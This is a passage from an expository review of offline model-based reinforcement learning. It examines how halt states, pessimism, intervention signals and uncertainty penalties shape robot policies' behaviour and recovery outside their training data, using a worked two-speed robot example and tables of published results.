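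The issue often does not show up in robot benchmarks because their designers added a constant reward for staying upright. Hopper's usual reward includes 1 for each step in which the robot has not fallen. Thomas and colleagues removed this bonus from their tasks so that the ordinary reward would not already encode safety. The bonus may also help explain why Kidambi and colleagues got good Hopper policies with a penalty of zero.

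### Learning from stops alone

Stops can also be useful while a learner is still exploring. In *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019) stopped a run and reset the learner to its starting point when further experience from that run was no longer worth collecting. A supervisor could trigger the stop, or the software could learn when to trigger it from states an expert had visited. The learner performed slightly worse but needed far less experience. These stops keep the learner in useful states, but the task's reward still determines what it does there.

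Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study a learner guided almost entirely by stops. The learner does not have the true reward. It starts with an imperfect policy, usually copied from demonstrations, and a supervisor presses an emergency stop when something goes wrong. Each stop gives a reward of −1 and every other step gives 0.

Many policies may avoid all stops, including some that do nothing useful. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the expert's, only the expert's behaviour avoids stops, but if the supervisor stops only one bad action in one bad state, almost any behaviour does. Pronovost and colleagues prove that whenever at least two behaviours avoid stops equally well, any fixed rule for choosing between them is wrong for some reward.

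The experiments compared two methods. RLIF, from earlier work, learns only to avoid stops, with some preference for varied actions. The new method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), also penalises departures from the starting policy, which carries information about the task. The supervisor in every experiment was a program, usually one that stopped the learner when its action was worth much less than the expert's.

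One set of experiments used Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. The supervisor stopped the craft if it descended too quickly near the ground. RIFT's policies learned to avoid the stops by landing, while RLIF's avoided them by staying too far from the ground to be stopped, and varied a good deal between training runs. When the stop rule was instead based on horizontal position and movement, some of RIFT's policies crashed because the rule didn't cover hitting the ground.

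Pronovost and colleagues then delayed each stop by a fixed number of steps after the action that caused it.

| Delay in steps | RLIF success rate | RIFT success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 4 | 46% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 12 | 44% | 99% |
| 16 | 39% | 99% |
| 20 | 35% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |
| 64 | 2% | 99% |

The 95 per cent intervals for RLIF are 16 to 27 points either side at delays of up to 20 steps, so the differences between those results mean little. The collapse at 32 steps is clear. With a long delay, the learner has to identify which of many earlier actions caused the stop. A halt state poses a similar problem if the models start to disagree only some time after the policy's mistake.

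Delays barely affected RIFT, but very frequent false alarms lowered its success rate. RIFT still succeeded 91 per cent of the time when the supervisor wrongly stopped 90 per cent of otherwise good runs, but 61 per cent of the time when the supervisor wrongly stopped 99 per cent. A false alarm ends the run, so the learner never observes what would have come later. A very strict detector in MOReL has the same side effect.

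In the experiment closest to a halt state, Pronovost and colleagues fine-tuned a Lunar Lander policy with the added reward set to 0 at every step, including stops. This reward did not favor any change, so the policy should have stayed close to the starting policy. But when the learning algorithm treated each stop as a termination, the policy shifted to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed.

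Their explanation is that fine-tuning implicitly rewards the policy for acting like the starting policy, and a termination cuts off all such future reward. That loss outweighed everything else. By the argument about signs, it deters termination only while the remaining reward is positive on balance. They dealt with the problem by treating stops as truncations, so the −1 is the only penalty for a stop.

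MOReL can't adopt that remedy, because it has no trustworthy estimate of the value beyond the boundary. But unlike the learners in these experiments, it has a reward for the task. If the two-speed example had a third action that parked the robot for 0 reward, parking would avoid U just as well as driving slowly. The halt would not favor either action, and the policy would drive slowly because that earns 0.8 per step.

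### Staying within the data under the wrong reward

Pessimism trains a policy to stay close to the data even when the reward is wrong. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that this alone can produce good behaviour. They replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. They then used five offline algorithms to train about 16,000 policies on the altered data, and evaluated the policies with the true rewards.

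Suppose both of the two-speed robot's speeds give a reward of 0 and the halt is worth −10. Driving slowly is then worth 0 and driving fast is worth −3.10. The policy drives slowly to avoid the halt, even though both speeds give the same reward.

Li and colleagues prove more generally that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm behaves as if it were maximising the logged reward while constrained to stay within the dataset's support for the whole run. They call this tendency a survival instinct. Their proof covers several algorithms, including MOReL, but their experiments used none that learn a dynamics model.

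The trained policy behaves well only if the data also meets two conditions. The log must cover everything the best policy would do. It must also have what the paper calls a positive bias, meaning that policies that stay within the data and do well on the wrong reward also do well on the true one. This often happens when bad runs are cut short. In the paper's small grid example, runs that touched lava stopped early, while those that reached a key could stay there forever. A pessimistic planner found the key with all three wrong rewards. A policy that copied the logged actions did not, because an action can be common in the log and still lead to a place where the logged data ends.

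The clearest results come from Hopper and Walker2d, where an episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps. The table gives average episode lengths for two of the algorithms. ATAC is provably pessimistic, and CQL came second to MOReL in the 2020 comparison. "Random" data come from an untrained policy and "medium" data from a partly trained one.

| Data and algorithm | Log | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
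|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper random, ATAC | 22 | 79 | 567 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
| Hopper medium, ATAC | 457 | 808 | 840 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Walker2d medium, ATAC | 840 | 977 | 990 | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d medium, CQL | 840 | 991 | 130 | 105 | 87 | 322 |

In the first row's data, the robot fell after 22 steps on average. Policies that ATAC trained on this data stayed up for hundreds of steps, even with a reward that favoured falling.

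The column for the true reward with falls removed matters for interpreting the others because Li and colleagues deleted the final transition of every run that ended in a fall before training on wrong rewards. If they had kept those transitions, the log would have included each fall as an ending, which works like an absorbing state inside the data. A policy could then have stayed within the data by falling over. With the transitions deleted, the log stops before the fall and whatever follows is outside the data, so survival depends on the falls being missing.

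Deleting the falls had a large effect of its own. On the random Hopper data, it lengthened ATAC's episodes from 79 steps to 567 with the true reward, so much of the gain in that row comes from the deletion rather than the change of reward. The averages in that row are also imprecise, with standard errors above 100 steps for three of the four policies trained without falls. For CQL on Walker2d, the deletion shortened episodes from 991 steps to 130, so the wrong rewards are not the main reason CQL did badly there. Li and colleagues suggest that CQL's value estimates may become unstable when no transition is marked as an ending.

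The effect was weaker where staying within the data was not enough to produce good behaviour. Every HalfCheetah run lasts 1,000 steps however badly the robot moves, so a run's length does not indicate its quality. On the random HalfCheetah data, CQL scored 30.7 on the D4RL scale with the true reward and no more than 1.0 with any of the wrong ones. On Hopper and Walker2d data collected by many different policies, the algorithms generally needed the true reward to do well, because some of the many ways to stay within the data were poor. More varied data can therefore make a policy more dependent on a correct reward.

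Li and colleagues also tested whether staying within safe data keeps a policy safe. They took 16 simulated navigation tasks, deleted every logged transition that broke a safety rule, and trained ATAC on the rest without giving it the rules. ATAC stayed within the violation limit in 9 tasks, though only barely in one of them. The best specialised method for each task, chosen from a published comparison, did so in 7. In the four tasks that involved driving in circles, ATAC's violations were roughly three to six times the limit.

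Li and colleagues used the true reward to choose the degree of pessimism in these experiments. For each dataset and each wrong reward, they ran trial policies in the simulator and kept the setting with the best true score. An operator with only a log and a faulty reward could not do that and would have to guess the right degree.

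## What the policy does in states where training always halted

When every action in a state is unknown, halting lowers the value of each one equally, so training does not favor actions that would lead back to known states. The deployed policy's behavior in the unknown state depends on other factors, such as how its neural network extrapolates.

### Why training does not favour recovery

Let W be a set of states in which every action is unknown. Suppose two policies choose the same actions everywhere outside W and run in the pessimistic MDP from the same starting state with the same random outcomes. Their runs are identical until they enter W, if they ever do. Any action in W leads to HALT on the next step, and from then on each policy collects −κ at every step. If the unknown state-action pair also gives −κ, as in the prose definition by Kidambi and colleagues, the two policies collect the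 same rewards throughout and therefore have equal values.

The two-speed robot's slow policy therefore has a value of 8 in the lane and −10 in U, whether it steers back from U or drifts across the bare floor. A perfect planner could return either version.

The tie is not quite exact if the penalty starts one step later, as in MOReL's formula. A policy that takes action a in an unknown state s then has the value

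V(s) = r(s, a) − γκ / (1 − γ)

Only the first term depends on the action, so the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. Suppose drifting gives a reward of 0 and steering back gives −0.05 because it uses more energy. With κ = 1 and γ = 0.9, drifting is worth −9 and steering back is worth −9.05, so the policy drifts. On the real floor, with no further disturbance, steering back is worth −0.05 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.15, while drifting forever is worth 0. The policy drifts to save energy because the halt in training removed the later reward for steering back.

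The greedy action can also be the right one. If the reward function rewards the robot for moving towards its lane, the policy will steer back. But if a walking robot earns reward mainly for forward speed, the greedy action when it stumbles is to lunge forward. The simulated Hopper robot lunged similarly when Pardo and colleagues treated a time limit as a true ending.

MOReL's practical version restores the exact tie, because every unknown pair brings the same single penalty. Its planner is a policy-gradient method, which makes an action more likely if the return that followed was above the state's average and less likely if it was below. When every action brings the same penalty, these adjustments cancel out on average. Chance can still shift the policy, but in no particular direction. States further outside the boundary do not get even this training, because no rollout reaches them.

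### Planning again at deployment

A robot could make a new plan from its current state instead of relying on a network trained earlier. Some of the planners that Kidambi and colleagues list for MOReL search for a new plan at every step.

If the search uses the same pessimistic MDP, though, it runs into the same tie. Every plan from U consists of one real step followed by HALT, so outside the known region a planner that looks hundreds of steps ahead behaves like one that looks a single step ahead. It takes the action with the highest immediate reward, or follows its tie-breaking rule, and does the same at the next step.

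Switching off the halt once the robot is outside would let the planner compare routes back, but only by using predictions that the detector has rejected. The other remedy is to record what happens in U and refit the model, which may make some of the pairs there known.

### Recoveries that the log covers

The tie occurs only in states where every action is unknown. A policy can learn a good deal about how to recover in states where at least one action is known.

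Suppose the robot's lane has an edge, E, and the log includes two actions there. Steering back gives a reward of 0 and returns the robot to the middle of the lane, K. Carrying straight on also gives 0 and takes it out to U. In the pessimistic MDP, steering back is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and carrying on is worth 0.9 × (−10) = −9, a gap of 16.2. If the floor outside is harmless and the robot can return from it in one step, carrying on is worth 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48, and the true gap is only 0.72. So the halt makes the advantage of turning back at the edge much larger than it is in the real environment.

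A halt-trained policy may therefore be very good at correcting small errors. How large an error it can correct depends on how far the log extends beyond the states that the policy normally visits. Noisy data should help by widening this coverage. MOReL's average return on Hopper stayed between 3,535 and 3,724 across its five datasets, whatever the amount of added noise. But nobody pushed the robots in these evaluations, so they could not show whether wider coverage improved recovery.

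The detector labels state-action pairs, not whole states, so a rare state can also have one known action among many unknown ones. If steering back is the only known action in U, it is worth 7.2 in the pessimistic MDP, while every other action halts and is worth −10, so the policy learns to steer back.

However, every step of the route back must be known. If the route takes three unrewarded steps, all known, it is worth 0.9³ × 8 = 5.83. If the third step is unknown, it is worth 0.9² × (−10) = −8.1. The policy may also choose a poor action because it is the only known one. Suppose the only action logged in U is parking, with a reward of 0 per step. Parking is then worth 0, and the policy parks, even if an untried turn would take the robot straight back to the lane.

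A known way back also doesn't help if training never visits the state. Exact planning finds a best action for every state, but a policy-gradient learner improves the policy only in the states its rollouts visit. The slow policy never leaves the lane in the model, so it gets no training in U unless some rollouts start there. MOReL draws its starting states from an estimate of the environment's usual starting states. Starting rollouts from all kinds of logged states, as some other methods do, would give the policy some training in any rare state the log contains.

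### How a neural network extrapolates

The same network weights produce the action in every state, so training in the lane also shapes what the robot does outside it. The policy's behaviour there is therefore not random, even when all actions have the same value. If the policy steers left more sharply the further right the robot is in its lane, it may well keep steering left just beyond the edge. That would be a real recovery, although the policy was never rewarded for it in U.

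*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) analyses networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. It proves that when such a network is very wide and trained by gradient descent, its predictions approach a straight line in every direction away from the origin. A steering correction could then keep growing with distance until the motors reached their limit. The correction would work on open floor, but not if the way back led around a shelf.

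MOReL's policy network instead has two hidden layers of 32 tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 or 1 for large inputs. As the state moves far from the data in one direction, the policy's action therefore approaches a fixed value, which can differ between directions. That action may be a hard turn towards the lane or away from it.

Larger networks often move towards a constant output on unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, then tested them on inputs increasingly unlike the training data, such as blurred photographs and sketches. The predictions usually moved towards the constant output with the lowest average training error. Unfamiliar inputs tended to produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on the network's constant terms.

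Whether that constant is cautious depends on what the network learned to predict. In one of Kang and colleagues' experiments, networks had to name the object in a picture or abstain. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0. With ten possible answers, a blind guess scores −3.5 on average. A network that predicted the score of each option therefore abstained more often as the pictures became noisier. A network trained only to name the object never abstained, because abstaining was never a correct label in its training data.

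A policy trained to copy logged actions may fall back to roughly the average logged action in states unlike those in its data. For example, a person keeping a robot in its lane steers left about as often as right, so a policy trained on those logs would drive straight ahead when outside the lane, and the robot would drift. MOReL can start planning from such a policy, and later training in the pessimistic MDP doesn't systematically push its actions in U away from this fallback.

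This application to policies is conjecture. Kang and colleagues tested single decisions and left imitation learning, policy gradients and multi-step problems to later work. They also concentrated on high-dimensional inputs, whereas a Hopper state has about a dozen numbers. Even with images there were exceptions. When they added speckled noise to photographs, a network that estimated people's ages gave higher estimates, which moved away from the constant, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A sensor fault that resembles something familiar could mislead a policy in a similar way.

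Evidence suggests that offline policies may stop behaving well even a short distance from their training data. In *RORL*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022) tested CQL policies for Walker2d by making small changes to the state readings, choosing the change within a size limit that most altered the policy's action. Performance fell significantly even when the changes were tiny, and CQL's value estimates varied sharply between neighbouring states.

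Yang and colleagues made CQL much more robust by training it to give similar values to neighbouring states. Smoothing alone can spread high values beyond the data, so their method, RORL, also lowers the estimated value of the policy's actions in altered states where several value networks disagree. It also trains the policy to act similarly in neighbouring states.

These tests imitate a faulty or hostile sensor. The robot's body has not moved, so the correct action is unchanged, and the policy should act as it would in the nearest familiar state. After a push, the robot is somewhere else and may need a different action, so the smoothing could help with sensor faults but hinder recovery from a push. CQL also has no halt state. The altered readings were the most disruptive the search could find, so ordinary faults should do less harm.

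### What a disturbance costs in a long deployment

A policy that drifts can lose very little by the measure used in training and almost everything in practice. Suppose that after deployment, something pushes the slow robot out of its lane with probability 0.02 per step, and that U gives no reward. If the policy steers back in one step,

V(K) = 0.8 + 0.9 × (0.98 × V(K) + 0.02 × 0.9 × V(K))

which gives V(K) = 7.86. If the policy drifts forever, V(U) is 0 and V(K) = 0.8 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.98) = 6.78. Training scored both policies at 8.

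Without discounting, the gap is far larger. The robot that returns spends one step outside for every 50 in its lane, so its long-run average reward is 0.8 × 50/51 = 0.784 per step. The robot that drifts earns 0.8 per step for an average of 50 steps and then nothing, so its long-run average is 0. Over 1,000 steps, the expected total reward is about 784 for the robot that returns and about 40 for the robot that drifts.

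Discounting hides most of this because it gives little weight to what happens after the push. A reward 50 steps away counts for only 0.9⁵⁰, or half a per cent, of its face value. Some pushes come sooner and matter more, but on average the robot's future after the first push carries only 15 per cent of its full weight. That average is the E[γᵀ] in MOReL's halt term. With larger discount factors, the difference becomes visible:

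| Discount factor | Value of either policy in training | Real value if it returns | Real value if it drifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 7.86 | 6.78 |
| 0.99 | 80 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| 0.999 | 800 | 784 | 38.1 |

A larger discount factor does not help the learner, though, because the two policies still tie in the pessimistic MDP, at 80 or at 800. The difference appears only when the evaluation includes the pushes and lets the run continue after them.

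### How deployed systems get into unknown states

A push that comes every 50 steps would appear in any log of reasonable length, so in the example something must have changed after logging ended. Perhaps the robot now works in a busier aisle where people brush against it. Worn wheels, a heavier load or a wet floor could have a similar effect, because the same action in the same state would no longer lead to the same place. A detector that judges state-action pairs by the old log may still label driving in the lane as known.

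Other events are missing from the log because they are rare. An event with a one-in-a-million chance at each step has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in a log of a million steps, the size of the datasets in MOReL's main experiments. A robot that makes 30 decisions a second would meet such an event about once every nine hours on average. Even if the event appears once in the log, one example is unlikely to make any route back known.

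Errors in the model have the same effect even when the environment has not changed. If the model omits a push that occurs on average once in 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one push over 1,000 steps is 63 per cent. The detector can also classify an unknown pair as known. A policy may also take a small risk. The two-speed robot does so when its chance of slipping is 0.01, and it then leaves its lane after 100 steps on average.

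A system may also start in an unfamiliar state. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) measured how much this can matter for robots that learned by ordinary trial and error. They trained policies from a nearly fixed pose, then tested them from poses with random joint angles. For comparison, they trained other policies from the same range of random poses. The table gives average returns, with the range of poses as a share of each joint's full range of movement.

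| Robot | Range of starting poses in the test | Trained on that range | Trained from a nearly fixed pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 30% | 2,359 | 644 |
| Walker2D | 50% | 1,793 | 199 |
| Walker2D | 100% | 585 | 10 |
| Ant | 100% | 3,139 | 1,647 |
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 2,002 | 2,118 |

When both training and testing used the fixed pose, Walker2D's return was 2,459. At the 30 per cent range, the policy trained on random poses came within about 4 per cent of that, so most of these poses were recoverable. The return of the policy trained from the fixed pose fell by about 74 per cent. At the full range, even the policy trained on random poses did badly, and many of the poses may be unrecoverable.

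HalfCheetah is the exception, since training on random poses gave it no advantage. Reda and colleagues suggest that HalfCheetah and Ant are naturally stable and settle into similar positions when dropped from very different poses. Such a body partly recovers without help from the policy. The experiments show that skill in a narrow set of states can fail to transfer to other recoverable states. They do not isolate the effect of a halt, because they had no learned model or detector.

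### Ending training at a fall

Designers of simulated walking tasks often end the episode when the robot falls, so a fall works much like a halt state. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) examined this choice. It trains simulated characters by trial and error to imitate recorded movements such as walking, kicking and backflips. In skills such as walking, an episode ends when the torso or head touches the ground, and the character gets zero reward for the remaining time. Rewards are otherwise positive, so no future earns less reward than a fall.

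Peng and colleagues end the episode when the character falls, both to discourage falls and to keep fallen states out of the training data. Early in training, the character falls constantly and can rarely get up. If episodes continued after a fall, most of the data would show the character struggling on the ground, and the network would use much of its capacity on those states. This is an argument for deliberately leaving recovery out of training so that the policy can learn the main skill first.

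They then trained policies with and without the ending. Unusually, they switched the ending off when evaluating every policy, so runs continued after a fall. A score of 1 is the highest possible return.

| Skill | Trained with the ending | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.355 |
| Spinkick | 0.848 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.974 |

Ending episodes early more than doubled the score on the three acrobatic skills and made almost no difference to walking. Most figures come from a single training run, although Peng and colleagues saw consistent behaviour across several runs.

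These results are evidence against simply removing the halt. When training continued after a fall, some characters learned to lie on the ground and mime the movement, which still earned part of the imitation reward. Training in fallen states gave these characters a chance to learn to get up, but miming was an easier way to earn reward.

The scores do not show that the policies whose training episodes ended at a fall could get up. Every evaluation began in the same state, and the scores are averages over whole runs, so a policy could score well by not falling. Peng and colleagues also pushed the characters at the pelvis for 0.2 seconds, raising the force in steps of 10 newtons until they fell. The running policy withstood forward pushes of up to 720 newtons and the walking policy up to 240. Neither policy was trained with pushes. Peng and colleagues suspect that the random variation in actions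 during training made them robust, which fits the argument that policies can learn to correct errors inside the region they have visited. But the test stopped at the fall, so it did not measure what the characters did afterwards.

Peng and colleagues trained two policies to imitate recordings of people getting up from the ground, one for lying face down and one for lying face up. They combined these with six other skills and made each skill more likely to run when its own policy estimated a higher value for the current state. After a fall, this system started the appropriate getting-up policy without a scripted rule. The recovery came from policies that had trained on the ground, but choosing them also depended on the other policies' value estimates being low there, even where those policies had little or no experience of lying down.

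### What the usual benchmarks leave out

Most evaluations keep the halt that was used in training. Reda and colleagues describe how the standard versions of Ant, Hopper and Walker2D end an episode when the robot falls, in both training and testing. Nothing after the fall affects the score, so a policy that would get up scores the same as one that would lie still. Logs collected in these environments also stop at the fall, so they contain no actions by a fallen robot, and a detector fitted to them is likely to label all such actions unknown. These benchmarks therefore end the run in many of the states where a halt-trained policy would have to act without guidance.

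Reda and colleagues also confirmed that treating the 1,000-step limit as a truncation, as Pardo and colleagues recommend, gives better policies, most clearly for Ant and HalfCheetah. They still treated falls as terminations, so the learner assigned zero value to anything a robot might do after falling.

HalfCheetah's runs continue however badly it moves. In the main experiments, MOReL's average returns on this robot were always below the best rival's, but only by 3 to 8 per cent. The gap would probably have been larger if its policies had often left the known region and become stuck, which suggests that they either seldom left or coped when they did.

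Ending a test at the boundary is still common practice. In *MIMIC-MJX*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a controller to move a simulated rat like a real one, using five-second clips of recorded movement, then tested it on three-hour recordings. Whenever the simulated rat strayed too far from the recorded pose, they ended the episode and reset the rat to the correct position. About 83 per cent of episodes were still running after two minutes. Zhang and colleagues note that errors tended to build up when the controller did not fully recover from a mistake. In the other 17 per cent of episodes, the reset made it impossible to observe whether the controller could have recovered from a larger mistake.

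A direct test of halting would train two policies on the same log, one with the halt and one without. It would start both in states that the detector labels unknown, let the runs continue through any fall, and count how often each policy returned to the known region. Some other controller would have to be able to return from each starting state, since failing where recovery is impossible would not be evidence about the training. It would also help to compare states just past the boundary with states further out, where extrapolation from the known region should matter less. Kidambi and colleagues did not run such a test. The policies that Peng, Reda, Yang and their colleagues tested had learned by other methods, so we cannot use their results to get a recovery rate for MOReL.

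## Penalising unknown states without ending the episode

A halt gives every action in an unknown state the same value because nothing afterwards counts. If the simulated episode continues, later rewards count, and steering back to the lane can be worth more than drifting. The learner must then estimate those rewards from predictions that a detector would have rejected.

### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

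Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, keep the learned model's transitions as they are and lower each predicted reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates the model's error at that state-action pair, and λ sets how heavily that error is penalised. A rollout continues after it leaves the data, so the policy also trains on imagined steps outside the data. Yu and colleagues point out that a policy could therefore, in principle, take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states, which MOReL's hard threshold rules out.

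In the two-speed example, suppose the model predicts that the robot can steer back from U in one step. The bare floor gives no reward, and the penalty there is c per step. Driving fast is then worth

V(K) = 1 + 0.9 × (0.95 × V(K) + 0.05 × (−c + 0.9 × V(K)))

which gives V(K) = (1 − 0.045c) / 0.1045. At c = 1 this is 9.14, compared with 8 for driving slowly, and it drops below 8 only when c exceeds 3.64. The halt also charged 1 per step, but it made driving fast worth only 3.79, because the robot went on paying forever.

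The penalty also gives returning and drifting different values. With c = 1, steering back from U is worth −1 + 0.9 × 9.14 = 7.22, while drifting forever is worth −10.

This ranking can be wrong if the prediction behind it is wrong. If the wheels can't grip the bare floor, the steering command has no effect and the robot never gets back. Driving fast is then really worth 6.90, less than driving slowly, but with c = 1 the trained policy still drives fast.

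MOPO shows how large the penalty must be to prevent this. Each step's error is the difference in real value between the state the model predicts and the state the robot reaches. The discounted sum of these differences along a rollout is the gap between predicted and real return. If each step's penalty is at least γ times that step's difference, the penalised return can't exceed the real one. In the example, the model predicts K, worth 6.90 under the fast policy, but the robot stays in U, worth 0, so the penalty must be at least 0.9 × 6.90 = 6.21. With that penalty, the penalised value of driving fast is exactly 6.90, and the policy drives slowly.

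Yu and colleagues also prove that the learned policy's real return is at least

J(π, M) − 2λ × E[u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + …]

for every policy π, where uₜ is the uncertainty at step t of a rollout in the model. Unlike MOReL's halt term, this sum covers every step, so a policy that soon returns to familiar states has a smaller error term than one that stays outside, provided the model predicts the return.

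The guarantee concerns the return from the usual starting states, so the policy may still not have learned the right action in U. Even with a penalty of 6.21, the policy chooses the useless steering command over drifting, because the model still predicts that steering works. The penalty can help if the uncertainty differs between actions. If the model predicts that both a left and a right turn lead back, but its prediction for the left turn is much more uncertain, the policy will turn right.

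A penalty at every step can also make recovery look worse than a fall. Suppose c = 5 and recovery takes three steps. Recovering is then worth −5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) + 0.729 × 8 = −7.7. If the model also contains a fall that ends the episode after one step, falling is worth −5. The policy would choose to fall, for the same reason that negative rewards can make a policy seek a halt.

The practical version does not keep the guarantee. Several neural networks each predict the next state and how much it might vary, and u is the largest predicted spread. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical backing, and they treat λ as a tunable setting. Rollouts start from logged states and last at most five steps, so the policy trains only a short way beyond the data.

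The MOPO experiments showed that imagined steps outside the data can be useful. One used logs of HalfCheetah learning to run, with the rewards recalculated to favour jumping. MOPO's policies averaged 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best run in the log. Without the penalty, the average was −981, with a standard deviation of 5,625. Another experiment used logs of Ant running straight ahead to train it to run at an angle. MOPO beat the best logged run at 30 degrees and nearly matched it at 45, but failed at 60 and 90. These policies left the data to earn more reward, so the results are better evidence of how far the model could generalise than of recovery from a push.

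### Shrinking the weight of the future

A different approach reduces how much the future counts after a violation. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give each state-action pair a continuation probability α between 0 and 1. Training then uses a modified reward and discount factor:

r̃(s, a) = α(s, a) × r(s, a)
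γ̃(s, a) = α(s, a) × γ

In their experiments α = exp(−λ × violation), where the violation is how far the system exceeds limits such as a maximum joint torque. The values are the same as if each step ended the episode with probability 1 − α, but the simulator doesn't reset, so the policy continues to collect experience after the violation.

If U has continuation probability α, steering back from it is worth α × 0.9 × V(K), and drifting without reward is worth 0. Driving fast is worth 1 / (0.145 − 0.0405α), which exceeds 8 when α is above 0.49. At α = 0 the method is equivalent to a halt worth 0, so the two actions in U tie again.

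The three treatments below all lead the robot to drive slowly, but they value the actions in U differently.

| Treatment of U | Steering back in one step | Drifting forever |
|---|---|---|
| Halt, −1 per step | −10 | −10 |
| Penalty of 5 per step | 2.2 | −50 |
| Continuation probability of 0.25 | 1.8 | 0 |

The advantage of steering back shrinks with α. At α = 0.01 it is 0.07, small enough that errors in a neural network's value estimates could easily hide it. The method also needs rewards that are never negative, because shrinking a future loss would make a violation attractive. Where a benchmark had negative rewards, Milosevic and colleagues added a constant to them during training.

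The two versions of their method treat rewards the same way but differ in how they treat the penalty that many algorithms apply when the policy departs from a reference policy. This penalty keeps updates small or actions varied. In the absorbing-state version, a failure to continue ends the whole decision process, so α shrinks later departure penalties as well as later rewards. In the virtual-termination version, α shrinks only later rewards, and the penalties keep their ordinary discount. After one violation with α = 0.25, the absorbing-state version therefore gives later departures a quarter of the weight that virtual termination gives them. Pronovost and colleagues encountered a related problem when a termination cut off the implicit reward for acting like the starting policy.

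Milosevic and colleagues tested virtual termination on three simulated human bodies with 18, 22 and 90 muscles. The reward was 1 minus a measure of effort, and violations covered walking speed, ground force, joint torque and muscle use. They compared virtual termination with Effort Weight Adaptation (EWA), an earlier method that adjusts the weight on effort during training. The score is the percentage of the walking cycle that falls within one standard deviation of human measurements. Each figure is the best average over three training runs.

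| Body | Virtual termination | EWA |
|---|---|---|
| 18 muscles | 75.9% | 75.8% |
| 22 muscles | 70.1% | 69.3% |
| 90 muscles | 62.9% | 64.6% |

The scores were close, but training was steadier with virtual termination. On the largest body, virtual termination reached its best score after 21 million steps, while EWA took 90 million. The absorbing-state version sometimes did better, reaching nearly 90 per cent on the smallest body, but its results varied more between runs.

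Results were mixed on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks that limit the total cost of violations. On PointGoal, neither version met the limit of 25 after a million steps. After three million, the absorbing-state version averaged 23.3, with a spread of 11.4. On CarButton, that version either exceeded the limit or lost most of its reward. Scaling down future rewards doesn't track accumulated cost, so it can't generally enforce a limit on the total.

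Milosevic and colleagues trained and tested all of these policies in the same environment. When a policy broke a limit, the simulator produced the true next states, so the policy could learn how to get back within the limit. An offline version would have to replace the observed violation with model uncertainty and the simulator with a learned model. The ranking in U would then depend on the model's predictions, as it does in MOPO. Milosevic and colleagues leave offline versions to future work.

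### Values at the end of a short rollout

MOPO's rollouts end after a few steps rather than at the boundary of the data, and the algorithm then bootstraps from the last state. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this can make training fail even when the model is perfect.

Suppose every rollout lasts k steps from a logged state. Some states can be reached at step k but no sooner, whatever the policy. Sims and colleagues call them edge-of-reach states. No rollout ever takes an action there, so the algorithm never updates their values, yet it uses those values as targets for the states before them. If the initial estimate is too high, further training in the model cannot correct it. An estimate of 50 for U, for instance, would make driving fast appear to be worth (1 + 0.045 × 50) / 0.145 = 22.4, and the policy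 would head for U as a result.

To separate this problem from model error, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the benchmark's simulator and kept the rollouts short. Model uncertainty is then zero, so every penalty based on it is zero too. They compared their own method, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), with MOBILE, a recent method that uses such a penalty.

| D4RL dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
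|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |

MOBILE collapsed on Hopper and Walker2d when given a perfect model. In a simpler test, a point moved around a plane, with rollouts of 10 steps and full episodes of 30. The estimated values grew without limit, and the final policy ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. Supplying the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4 per cent of the states seen in training, solved the problem.

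Sims and colleagues conclude that uncertainty penalties on these benchmarks work mainly by accident. Uncertainty tends to be higher far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie, so the penalties discourage policies from going there. In a Walker2d run where the estimated values exploded, the model's predicted rewards stayed below 10, but justifying those values would have required rewards of about 100 million. This is good evidence that model exploitation didn't cause that failure. But Sims and colleagues note that models of these benchmarks are unusually accurate, so model error may matter more elsewhere.

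They describe the collapse as a failure of every method with an uncertainty penalty, and they count MOReL among those methods. That claim is too broad for MOReL's original version, which uses much longer rollouts and gives the halt a fixed low value, leaving no untrained estimate to exploit there.

RAVL trains several value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates as the target. The estimates differ most in states the networks were not trained on, so edge-of-reach states get low values and the policy learns to avoid them, as it would with a halt. Any ranking of actions within those states comes from extrapolation.

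### Longer rollouts and harder thresholds

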